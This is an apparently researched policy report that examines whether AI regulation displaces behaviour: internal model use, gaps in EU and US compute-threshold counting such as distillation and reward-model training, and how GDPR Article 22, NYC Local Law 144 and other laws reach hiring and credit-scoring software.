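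As internal use becomes more valuable, even a rule that costs little to follow could also lead a developer to keep a model inside. Suppose Tolmer would earn $10 million by releasing a model, or gain $7 million by keeping it as a research tool that no rival has. A rule that costs $1 million to follow reduces the earnings from release to $9 million, and Tolmer still releases the model. If better models raise the value of exclusive use to $9.5 million, the same rule leads Tolmer to keep the model inside, though it would have released the model without the rule.

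Patel adds that companies may hold models back because they fear future rules. Patel expects AI to start automating some office jobs from end to end within a year or two. If each release then threatens another group of workers, companies may expect the public or the government to punish them for releasing models, but not for using the same models for internal research.

The opposing case uses the same figures. If exclusive use were worth $12 million, Tolmer would keep the model inside with or without the rule. The rule changes the decision only when exclusive use is worth between $9 million and $10 million. A stricter rule that cost $4 million would widen that range to between $6 million and $10 million, but exclusive use of the most valuable research models would still be worth more than that, and those may be the models that worry people most. Likewise, a ban on release displaces no use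 if the company can't control the model well enough to release it anyway.

Keeping a model inside avoids less regulation than it might appear to, because California and New York already require large developers to assess the risks of internal use. It also means giving up sales. Some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which is a worry about releasing too much. GovAI found that delays became rarer over time, possibly because the companies had become more commercial and built up legal teams, or because regulators had clarified the rules.

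So far, the opposing case fits the record better. Most of the pressures on Patel's list, such as the labour of preparing a release and the race to build the next model, would exist without any release rule. Only the legal work and the fear of a government reaction depend on regulation, and that fear may be the hardest effect to measure. If companies hold models back because they expect a law, the drop in releases will come before the law, so comparing the years just before and just after it won't show the drop.

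## Can developers move capability out of the training that compute thresholds count?

Developers can make a model more capable in several ways that compute thresholds miss, but developers seem to choose these methods because the methods work better or cost less. The EU's threshold counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It leaves out the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs train a smaller one, the compute a model uses to answer questions, and the tools people connect to the model.

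### Why laws count operations

A model's errors fall at a fairly predictable rate as developers use more training compute (arithmetic operations), a pattern researchers call a scaling law. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, lists the practical advantages of basing a rule on training compute. Every developer needs compute, can estimate the amount before training starts, and can document it afterwards. Large amounts are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million.

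The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation that works for many language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are word fragments. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

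Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. For example, while OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then scores jumped when training compute reached around 2 × 10²² operations.

### What the thresholds count

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer can rebut the EU's presumption by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

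SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes later. The Commission's non-binding guidelines are much more detailed.

| Computing used for | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the developer reuses | Counted | Counted |
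| Generating synthetic training data | Counted unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Tests and failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users' requests | Not counted | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data are training examples that a model has written. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, the EU counts the compute used to generate all 100. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

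The EU's figure dates from 2023. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The 2026 amendment to the Act appears to have left the threshold at 10²⁵. It dealt with problems such as missing technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

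France and Germany wanted a higher EU compute threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Raising it would exempt large models that aren't especially capable, but it would also leave more room below the threshold for models that get their capability from something other than the training it counts.

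### Training after pretraining

Suppose Tolmer pretrains a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold, then uses another 4 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Tolmer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. If it planned both steps from the beginning, it would have to do so before pretraining ended, and perhaps before pretraining began.

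Tolmer couldn't avoid this by releasing the base model and calling the improved version a new one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that anything the original provider does after the large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. However, the guidelines only require an estimate to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement, so Tolmer could in good faith report 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the threshold.

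Moving compute from pretraining to later training therefore doesn't take it out of the EU's count. Pistillo and Villalobos worried about this move mainly under a 2023 American executive order, which didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

But an operation spent on later training can add more capability than one spent on pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group, compared two OpenAI models in a 2025 article that it wrote with Google DeepMind staff. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The model o1, which had gone through extra training in step-by-step reasoning, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimated that this training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that the same amount of extra pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. (OpenAI hasn't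 confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also spent longer on each answer, so training may not explain the whole gain.)

These models are now old, but they show why a single compute total can mislead. Suppose two models each used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the first only for pretraining and the second partly for a lot of reasoning training. The EU would count them as equal, although the second might be far better at finding software flaws.

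Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a fix for American law that would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They reasoned from a scaling law in which a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Error measurements vary by about 1%, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before we can be confident it is real. A 2% improvement requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they rounded up. This threshold is a sensible way to detect a general improvement, but it would probably miss the fine-tuning that gave o1 its large gains in science and mathematics, which took less than 10% of the original training compute. The EU's rule would cover such a case because it counts all fine-tuning.

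The EU's count has a gap because it excludes compute used to train reward models. If 2.5 × 10²⁴ of Tolmer's later operations had gone into training a reward model, they wouldn't count, and the total would fall from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models, along with a "universal verifier", for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

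How much this matters depends on how developers divide their compute between pretraining and later training. According to Epoch AI, pretraining took 90% to 99% of the total when the EU drafted the AI Act. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that began at 10% of pretraining would equal it within four to seven months. Growth that fast can't continue much longer than that because the developer would run out of chips. Developers rarely publish the split, so it is hard to know how much it has changed in the largest models of 2026.

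### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from which token came next in a text. A teacher can also provide the probability it gives to every other token, so the student learns more from each example, including which wrong tokens are nearly right and which are absurd.

Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary widely. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, distilled models performed as well as ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They also suggest that distillation and related methods can save up to about 90%, partly because some students were around a tenth of their teacher's size. That estimate is less convincing, since a student that small may perform worse than its teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of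 its teacher's capability and needed about 3% of the compute. All of these models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the figures are better evidence that distillation works than of how much it saves today.

Suppose Tolmer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and a student model with 3 × 10²⁴. The teacher's training compute is five times the EU threshold. The guidelines exclude the teacher's training from the student's total, so the student appears to be well below the threshold.

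However, the guidelines do count the computing that a teacher uses to write private training data for the student. This could be a large amount. Producing a token takes about a third as much computing as training on one, or roughly two operations per parameter. If the teacher has 400 billion parameters and writes 10 trillion tokens, the total is:

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ operations

Adding the student's own 3 × 10²⁴ gives 1.1 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. If the teacher wrote only 2 trillion tokens, the total would be 4.6 × 10²⁴, under the threshold. Tolmer could also keep the computing used to generate the teacher's text out of the count by publishing that text, because the guidelines exempt public synthetic data. However, its rivals could then train on the text too.

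The Commission might also be able to cover Tolmer's student by arguing that it is a version of its teacher and has the same legal status. The Commission's guidelines define a "model" broadly, partly because distillation makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. Tolmer would reply that a separate network with its own weights is a separate model, and that a rule excluding the teacher's compute would make little sense otherwise. The guidelines don't clearly settle this.

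If Tolmer sells both models, it must at least assess the teacher's risks. Pistillo and Villalobos worry more about a developer that keeps the teacher "incognito" and sells only the student. The Commission's test for internal use might still cover such a teacher, since Tolmer needed the teacher to make its product. But that would stretch the idea of a process "essential" to a product, especially if Tolmer stopped using the teacher once the student was ready.

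### Growing a larger model from a smaller one

A developer can also copy a trained model's parameters into part of a larger network, then train the whole network. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20% to 76%, depending on the technique.

They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, which count the compute used to produce any weights that a developer reuses. If Tolmer grew a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations into a larger one with another 7 × 10²⁴, the EU would count 1.1 × 10²⁵. Growing a model can still reduce the total compute it needs. A model that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations from scratch might take half that in total, and would then be legitimately below the threshold.

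Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or even 2 × 10²⁴. It's hard to see why expansion should get special treatment, since any better training method has the same effect. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* includes an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, there would be four doublings in three years, and a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ operations using only about 6 × 10²³. These gains matter far more than the choice to expand an old model, and a regulator can account for them only by revising the threshold regularly.

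### More computing and better tools during use

A trained model can do better with more compute for each answer, for example by reasoning for longer or by writing a thousand answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less.

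On that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁶. Neither the EU nor California would count the extra computing, because it isn't training.

The model has to do the extra computing for every answer. A model of that size uses roughly 10¹¹ operations to produce a token. At 1,000 times the usual rate, it would use 10¹⁴ for each token it delivered. The saving in training is about 10²⁶ operations, so the extra computing would cancel it after about 10¹² tokens, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly. If Tolmer used the model only for its own staff to search a few hundred networks for security flaws, it would never come close. The route therefore suits a company with a few valuable tasks, or a small group of skilled attackers, better than a company with millions of customers.

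Tools can raise capability without more training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's Claude models to software that lets them work as programmers. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without. Compute thresholds don't count this gain because they apply to the model, and the tools are part of the system built around it.

The Code of Practice doesn't require developers to reassess a model below the EU threshold after such changes, no matter how much computing or how many tools they add.

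### When other companies continue the training

The EU has a separate rule for a company that modifies somebody else's model. The Commission considers this "downstream modifier" to be the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

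In the first example, Tolmer added 4 × 10²⁴ operations to its own base model. If an unrelated company had done this instead, it would have become a provider, because the added compute is half of the 8 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the original model. The original training compute would also count toward the company's total, bringing it to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and triggering the presumption of systemic risk.

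The rule is relative because a larger model needs more compute to absorb the same amount of new data. But for the largest models, the limit can exceed the compute it takes to create a systemic-risk model from scratch. A third of 5 × 10²⁵ is about 1.7 × 10²⁵, so a company could use nearly that much compute to modify Tolmer's teacher and still not count as a provider.

Several small modifications can also add up. Suppose Tolmer publishes the base model's weights, and three unrelated companies improve the model in turn. Each adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes the result for the next.

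| | Total compute | Addition as a share of Tolmer's original | Addition as a share of the model received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolmer's base model | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | – | – |
| After company A | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 31% | 31% |
| After company B | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 31% | 24% |
| After company C | 1.55 × 10²⁵ | 31% | 19% |

The model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP at company A, and the three companies together nearly double it. None of them uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, whichever model counts as the original. Tolmer's own model is still below the threshold, so Tolmer has no systemic-risk duties either.

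The guidelines contain no rule for adding up the work of successive modifiers. The Commission could respond that one third is only an indicator and that company C's change was significant in itself. It could also designate the final model as posing systemic risk, though it would still have to decide which company was responsible. If the companies were working on Tolmer's behalf, for example as contractors, their training would count as Tolmer's own.

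Secrecy about the original model's compute would make the rule stricter. A modifier that doesn't know this figure and can't estimate it has to use a fixed limit instead. For a model without systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, which each of the three companies would exceed by a factor of about 75.

This problem may be hypothetical. When the European Commission consulted on a draft in 2025, its AI Office knew of no modification large enough to bring a company under the systemic-risk rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission likewise expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. But at $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, each company in the example would spend only about $2.5 million, so cost alone won't prevent the problem.

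### Did the thresholds change how developers train?

The evidence mostly suggests that developers didn't start distilling models to avoid compute thresholds. Researchers described distillation in 2015, nine years before the EU adopted its threshold. Developers distil models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run, as Epoch AI explains. They would have the same reason to do it in a country with no AI law.

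Developers also have a technical reason to use reasoning training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Developers were already training leading models on about 15 trillion tokens, out of an estimated world stock of around 300 trillion. A developer in that position would look for other ways to improve its models regardless of which training compute the law counted.

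The largest developers also show little sign of trying to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models over that threshold at the end of 2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months. A company whose main model is far above the threshold gains nothing by moving a tenth of its training elsewhere.

A response to the threshold is more likely from medium-sized developers whose models would otherwise land just above it, or from large developers deciding how to make their smaller models. Economists look for a similar response to taxes by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. If 12 new models were trained with between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations and only three with between 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁵, that would be fairly good evidence that the threshold had affected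 developers' plans. The evidence would be better if no such cluster had existed before 2024.

Even then, it would be hard to tell what the developers had changed. They might have trained smaller models, moved compute into a teacher model, or just chosen the lowest estimate that the 30% margin allows. Only moving compute into a teacher would be displacement. Most developers don't publish their compute figures, so outsiders would have trouble even finding the cluster.

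### Counting the whole project

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that regulators count everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models, data preparation, and discarded versions. It cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that helped teach it. Developers can report such low figures even without a threshold, and a legal reason to keep them low would make it more attractive to leave out related training.

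They set out seven principles in all. Besides counting the whole project, a regulator would:

- exempt open models and data that the developer got free from others;
- exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests;
- accept reasonable estimates;
- require an itemised report that auditors can check;
- set separate thresholds for compute and for money spent;
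- update the rules regularly.

A developer can replace machine-written training data, which take a lot of compute to produce, with examples from paid human experts, which take none. The other thresholds don't cover this substitution, but the experts' fees would still count towards the separate limit on cost.

Under these principles, Tolmer's student would have a total of at least 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations, because the teacher's 5 × 10²⁵ would count. But a teacher may have many students. If Tolmer also used the teacher to train ten models small enough to run on a phone, the teacher's compute would count toward each one, and all ten would exceed the threshold. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that closely related models are a problem and suggest that lawmakers might regulate developers or families of models instead.

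A simpler remedy would be to cover a student model only if its training cost more than a set amount. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before negotiations with the governor, covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. A rule like that would exempt the phone models, but it would also exempt Tolmer's student, whose own training cost about $3 million at the price used above.

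The three successive modifiers would do better under Casper and colleagues' principles than under the EU's rules. Each got an open model free from another developer, so each would count only its own 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The principles exempt the compute already spent on such a model because nobody may know how much it was, and because anyone can download the model anyway. A developer that released its own half-finished model and then continued training might still have to count the earlier compute, if it had released the model within about six months of starting the new project. Companies in a formal partnership would count as one developer, but three developers who built on each other's work without such a partnership would not.

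Under whole-project accounting, someone also has to decide where a project ends. A company might discover a better training method in one experiment and use it in five later models. The EU avoids the question by not counting compute whose only contribution was what people learned from it. That rule is easier to apply, but it gives developers a reason to describe compute-heavy preparatory work as research. Itemised reports would at least let an auditor see where the company drew the line.

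### Is an imperfect threshold good enough?

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only needs to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from around October 2024, describes a system in which regulators require tests for dangerous capabilities on every model above the threshold, then restrict a model only if the tests give a reason to. Without the threshold, regulators would have to require tests on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, which would hurt small companies most. Epoch AI accepts much of this. It expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute, even as total training compute becomes a worse measure of what any one model can do.

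This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because testing can clear them. It helps less with dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody is required to test those. The EU's power to designate them is a partial remedy, but the Commission first has to learn that such a model exists and is capable enough. Caputo expects the 10²⁵ figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because the AI Office has limited staff and needs a way to decide where to look.

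How much distillation undermines a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to give early warning of a new danger, distillation does limited damage. A student model normally learns from a teacher that already has the dangerous ability, so regulators who tested the teacher would know what to look for in the student. If the threshold is meant to ensure that every dangerous model has safeguards, the student matters as much as the teacher, and it may be easier to copy and run.

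Early warning also fails if regulators never see the teacher. Suppose Tolmer's teacher can break into well-defended networks, and Tolmer keeps it in-house and sells only the student. A customer or an outside researcher may eventually find out what the student can do, but by then the student is on the market, and Tolmer's staff may have had the stronger model for months.

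## When software ranks people and a person decides, which step does the law reach?

Which step the law reaches depends on how much influence the software must have before the law applies. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has the narrowest wording, and its main rule on automation can cease to apply when a person is involved in the decision. Discrimination law is the broadest, and a court can examine a ranking under it no matter who makes the final choice. Most other laws fall in between, and some leave employers to judge how much their software matters.

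### Adding a person to an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice, this bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

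In the earlier hiring example, software passed the top 50 of 1,000 applicants to a recruiter. Nobody looked at the other 950, so those rejections were automated even on a strict reading. The employer could respond by having the recruiter open each of the 950 files, glance at the score for ten seconds and click "confirm". That would take about two hours and 40 minutes. If this review counted as human involvement, Article 22 would no longer apply.

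Token human review probably wouldn't count as human involvement in the decision. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar view of Uber, which had cut off drivers after its software flagged possible fraud. The court found that staff had played little more than a symbolic part in those decisions.

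If a recruiter spent two minutes on each file and sometimes overruled the software, the decision would probably no longer be "solely" automated. This review would take about 32 hours, or most of a working week, which is still a small expense for a large employer. However, the recruiter might not catch many mistakes.

### When a credit score is the decision

The person who decides may also work for a different company from the one that produces the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to banks and other businesses. After SCHUFA gave a bank negative information about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, the bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.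 It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The state data protection authority took no action, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges there asked the EU's highest court what counts as a decision. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the judges worked through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
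2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The score was itself an automated decision because the bank "draws strongly" on it, so SCHUFA could produce such scores only under one of Article 22's exceptions.

The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation. The bank might have to, but it couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The judges described this as a risk of circumventing Article 22. The ruling is an unusually clear case of a court extending a rule to an earlier stage because the rule would otherwise fail at the later one.

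The judgment doesn't give a figure for "strongly". If a bank turns down 98% of low scorers, the score is clearly decisive. If it turns down 60%, it is uncertain whether the score is decisive. A bank could go from 98% to 60% by properly considering applicants' income, which would be an improvement. But it might instead ask for income on the form and not consider it.

It is also unclear what happens when the same organisation produces the score and makes the decision. The judges based part of their reasoning on a three-party situation, in which the bank lacks information that the credit agency has. An employer that runs its own scoring software already has such information. Its applicants could still argue that a score which settles almost every case is the real decision, but they couldn't argue that the employer lacks the information to explain it.

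Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law exempts credit scoring. The court pointed out that the law regulated the use of a score but not its creation, so the law might not authorise what SCHUFA does.

In February 2025 the EU court ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that such a customer can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a formula alone isn't enough. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer can see. The ruling expands the right to an explanation for people covered by Article 22, but doesn't change who is covered.

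Lawmakers are also revising the article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. The member states were less keen, and a compromise text from April 2026 keeps the prohibition but loosens the contract exception, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A company could rely on that exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October and will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The April text would make automated decisions easier to justify but would leave the word "solely" and the SCHUFA judgment unchanged.

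### New York City's test of influence

New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) instead covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. It defines an employment decision as screening candidates, so the law applies at the ranking stage, whoever makes the final choice. Employers that use a covered tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

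"Substantially assist" could describe almost any score a recruiter looks at. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed the phrase to cases where the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or based on other evidence.

The rule's example confirms that an employer needs an audit even if the software only screens résumés early on and has no part in the final choice. If a score counts for 90% of the decision about whom to interview and 10% of the decision about whom to hire, the example suggests that 90% is the relevant weight.

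An employer can easily avoid the second situation on paper. Suppose it gives a software score 40% of the weight at screening, a recruiter's rating 35%, and years of experience 25%. The law covers the tool because its score has the most weight. The employer then asks the supplier to report two scores, one for skills and one for "fit", and gives each 20%. The software still carries 40% of the weight, but the heaviest single criterion is now the recruiter's rating. The city could argue that two outputs from one tool are really one criterion, but it would first have to find out that the employer had split the score.

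Lawyers for workers predicted this kind of response. In New York City's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp warned in January 2023 that employers would describe any tool as one part of a holistic review. It also objected that the department had deleted "or modify" from an earlier draft, which had covered software used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted an even narrower rule that applied only when employers relied solely on the software. The department kept the three situations in its definition. Soon afterwards Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, observed that the definition appears to let employers skip the audit in any other situation.

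In a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, the hospital group NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, or about 29 for each. It needed software to get through them, and argued that a ten-day wait would prolong nursing shortages. Such an employer might find it easier to reduce the software's official weight in hiring decisions than to wait.

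### What did employers do?

In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. *Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

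The study can't show that this is mass disobedience, though it looks like it. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, or may have correctly decided that its software falls outside the rule. It may never have heard of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have finished an audit and kept it private to limit its legal risk. A few may have sent notices by email or put the report where the students didn't find it. Only some of these employers are breaking the law, and outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

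The compliance rate is unknown because we don't know how many of the 267 employers the law covers. If 20 of them used covered tools, the 14 published audits would mean that 70% had complied, but if 200 did, the rate would be only 7%. The count of 14 may also be too high, because some employers publish audits without having to. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

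The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it leaves out much of the job market, including many low-paid jobs. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. These limits affect the counts, but a bigger and better sample would still lack the denominator.

Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. In that case, the law suppressed the use of these tools rather than moving it to another stage.

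The other 23 may include two kinds of employer. One has always treated the software's score as a minor factor, so the law changed nothing for it. The other relied on the score before the law, then rewrote its scoring form after reading the rule. Only the second is an example of displacement, and only if its recruiters' behaviour changed along with the form. If they kept following the score as before, the employer is breaking the rule. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need hiring records from before the council passed the law in 2021 and from after it took effect.

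Audits under Local Law 144 compare groups using an "impact ratio", which is a group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. In an example in the city's rule, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 44.7 / 54.3 = 0.82. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law doesn't ban tools with low ratios, but publishing a low ratio could invite a lawsuit. Most of the 386 ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, either because the tools are mostly fair by this measure or because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't cover them.

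Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 a day, and Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, so an employer with bad audit results might save money by withholding them, even if it were certain to be fined.

A fine was far from certain. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York State's auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. City officials had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When they rang the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

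The department accepted most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could show that recruiters see the score in red at the top of the screen, which a written policy about "holistic review" would not reveal. But the department would need to see tools from employers that have not published audits, because checking published audits more carefully only improves compliance among employers that already accept that the law covers them.

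The city hasn't announced any plan to change the rule itself. Its official page still shows the 2023 text, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, lists plans for tow trucks, pedicabs and hidden fees but none for hiring software.

### Preparatory tasks in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act first classifies a tool by its intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes software intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so a ranking tool is on the list even if a manager makes every hiring decision. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. The exempt categories include software that performs a "preparatory task" for an assessment.

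A supplier could call almost any ranking preparatory, since a person makes an assessment afterwards. But the exemption doesn't apply to a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. A tool that scores applicants on how well they would do the job closely fits that definition. The exemption is a better fit for software that converts résumés to a standard format or removes duplicates.

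This is a neat solution to the relabelling problem because it depends on what the software does to a person's data, not on how heavily a recruiter relies on it. It is incomplete because the supplier makes the first judgement about whether its tool is exempt, though it has to document its reasons. Suppose a supplier sells a tool that highlights relevant passages in each résumé and sorts the files by how many it finds. The supplier might say that the tool only organises documents. A regulator would probably reply that counting someone's relevant experience and sorting by it is an evaluation of that person.

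The argument has few consequences for now, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. Until then, a European job applicant depends mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

### California and Colorado

California has two sets of rules with very different reach. The state's privacy agency finished its regulations on automated decisions in September 2025, and companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

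Earlier drafts of California's rules also covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, but the agency removed that phrase in 2025 after businesses objected. New York City kept its equivalent phrase but defined it narrowly. Both changes excluded tools whose scores a person weighs with other evidence. California's rules do specify what the person has to do, so an employer can't satisfy them by having someone just click "confirm" on every result.

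California's Civil Rights Council took the broad approach. Its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to any computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates" human decision-making about a job. They also require employers to keep the related data for four years. The same hiring tool could therefore fall outside the state's privacy rules but still be covered by its civil rights rules.

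Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. It defined a substantial factor as one that assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. A score that a recruiter treats as one of five considerations could easily meet that test, because it could change the outcome in a close case.

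The law never took effect in that form. Legislators delayed it to June 2026, then in May appear to have replaced it with a lighter law, SB 26-189, which is due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision. That still includes software that produces a ranking for a person to read, though how much it covers will depend on what the state's attorney general and the courts count as material.

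### Suing the company that supplies the ranking

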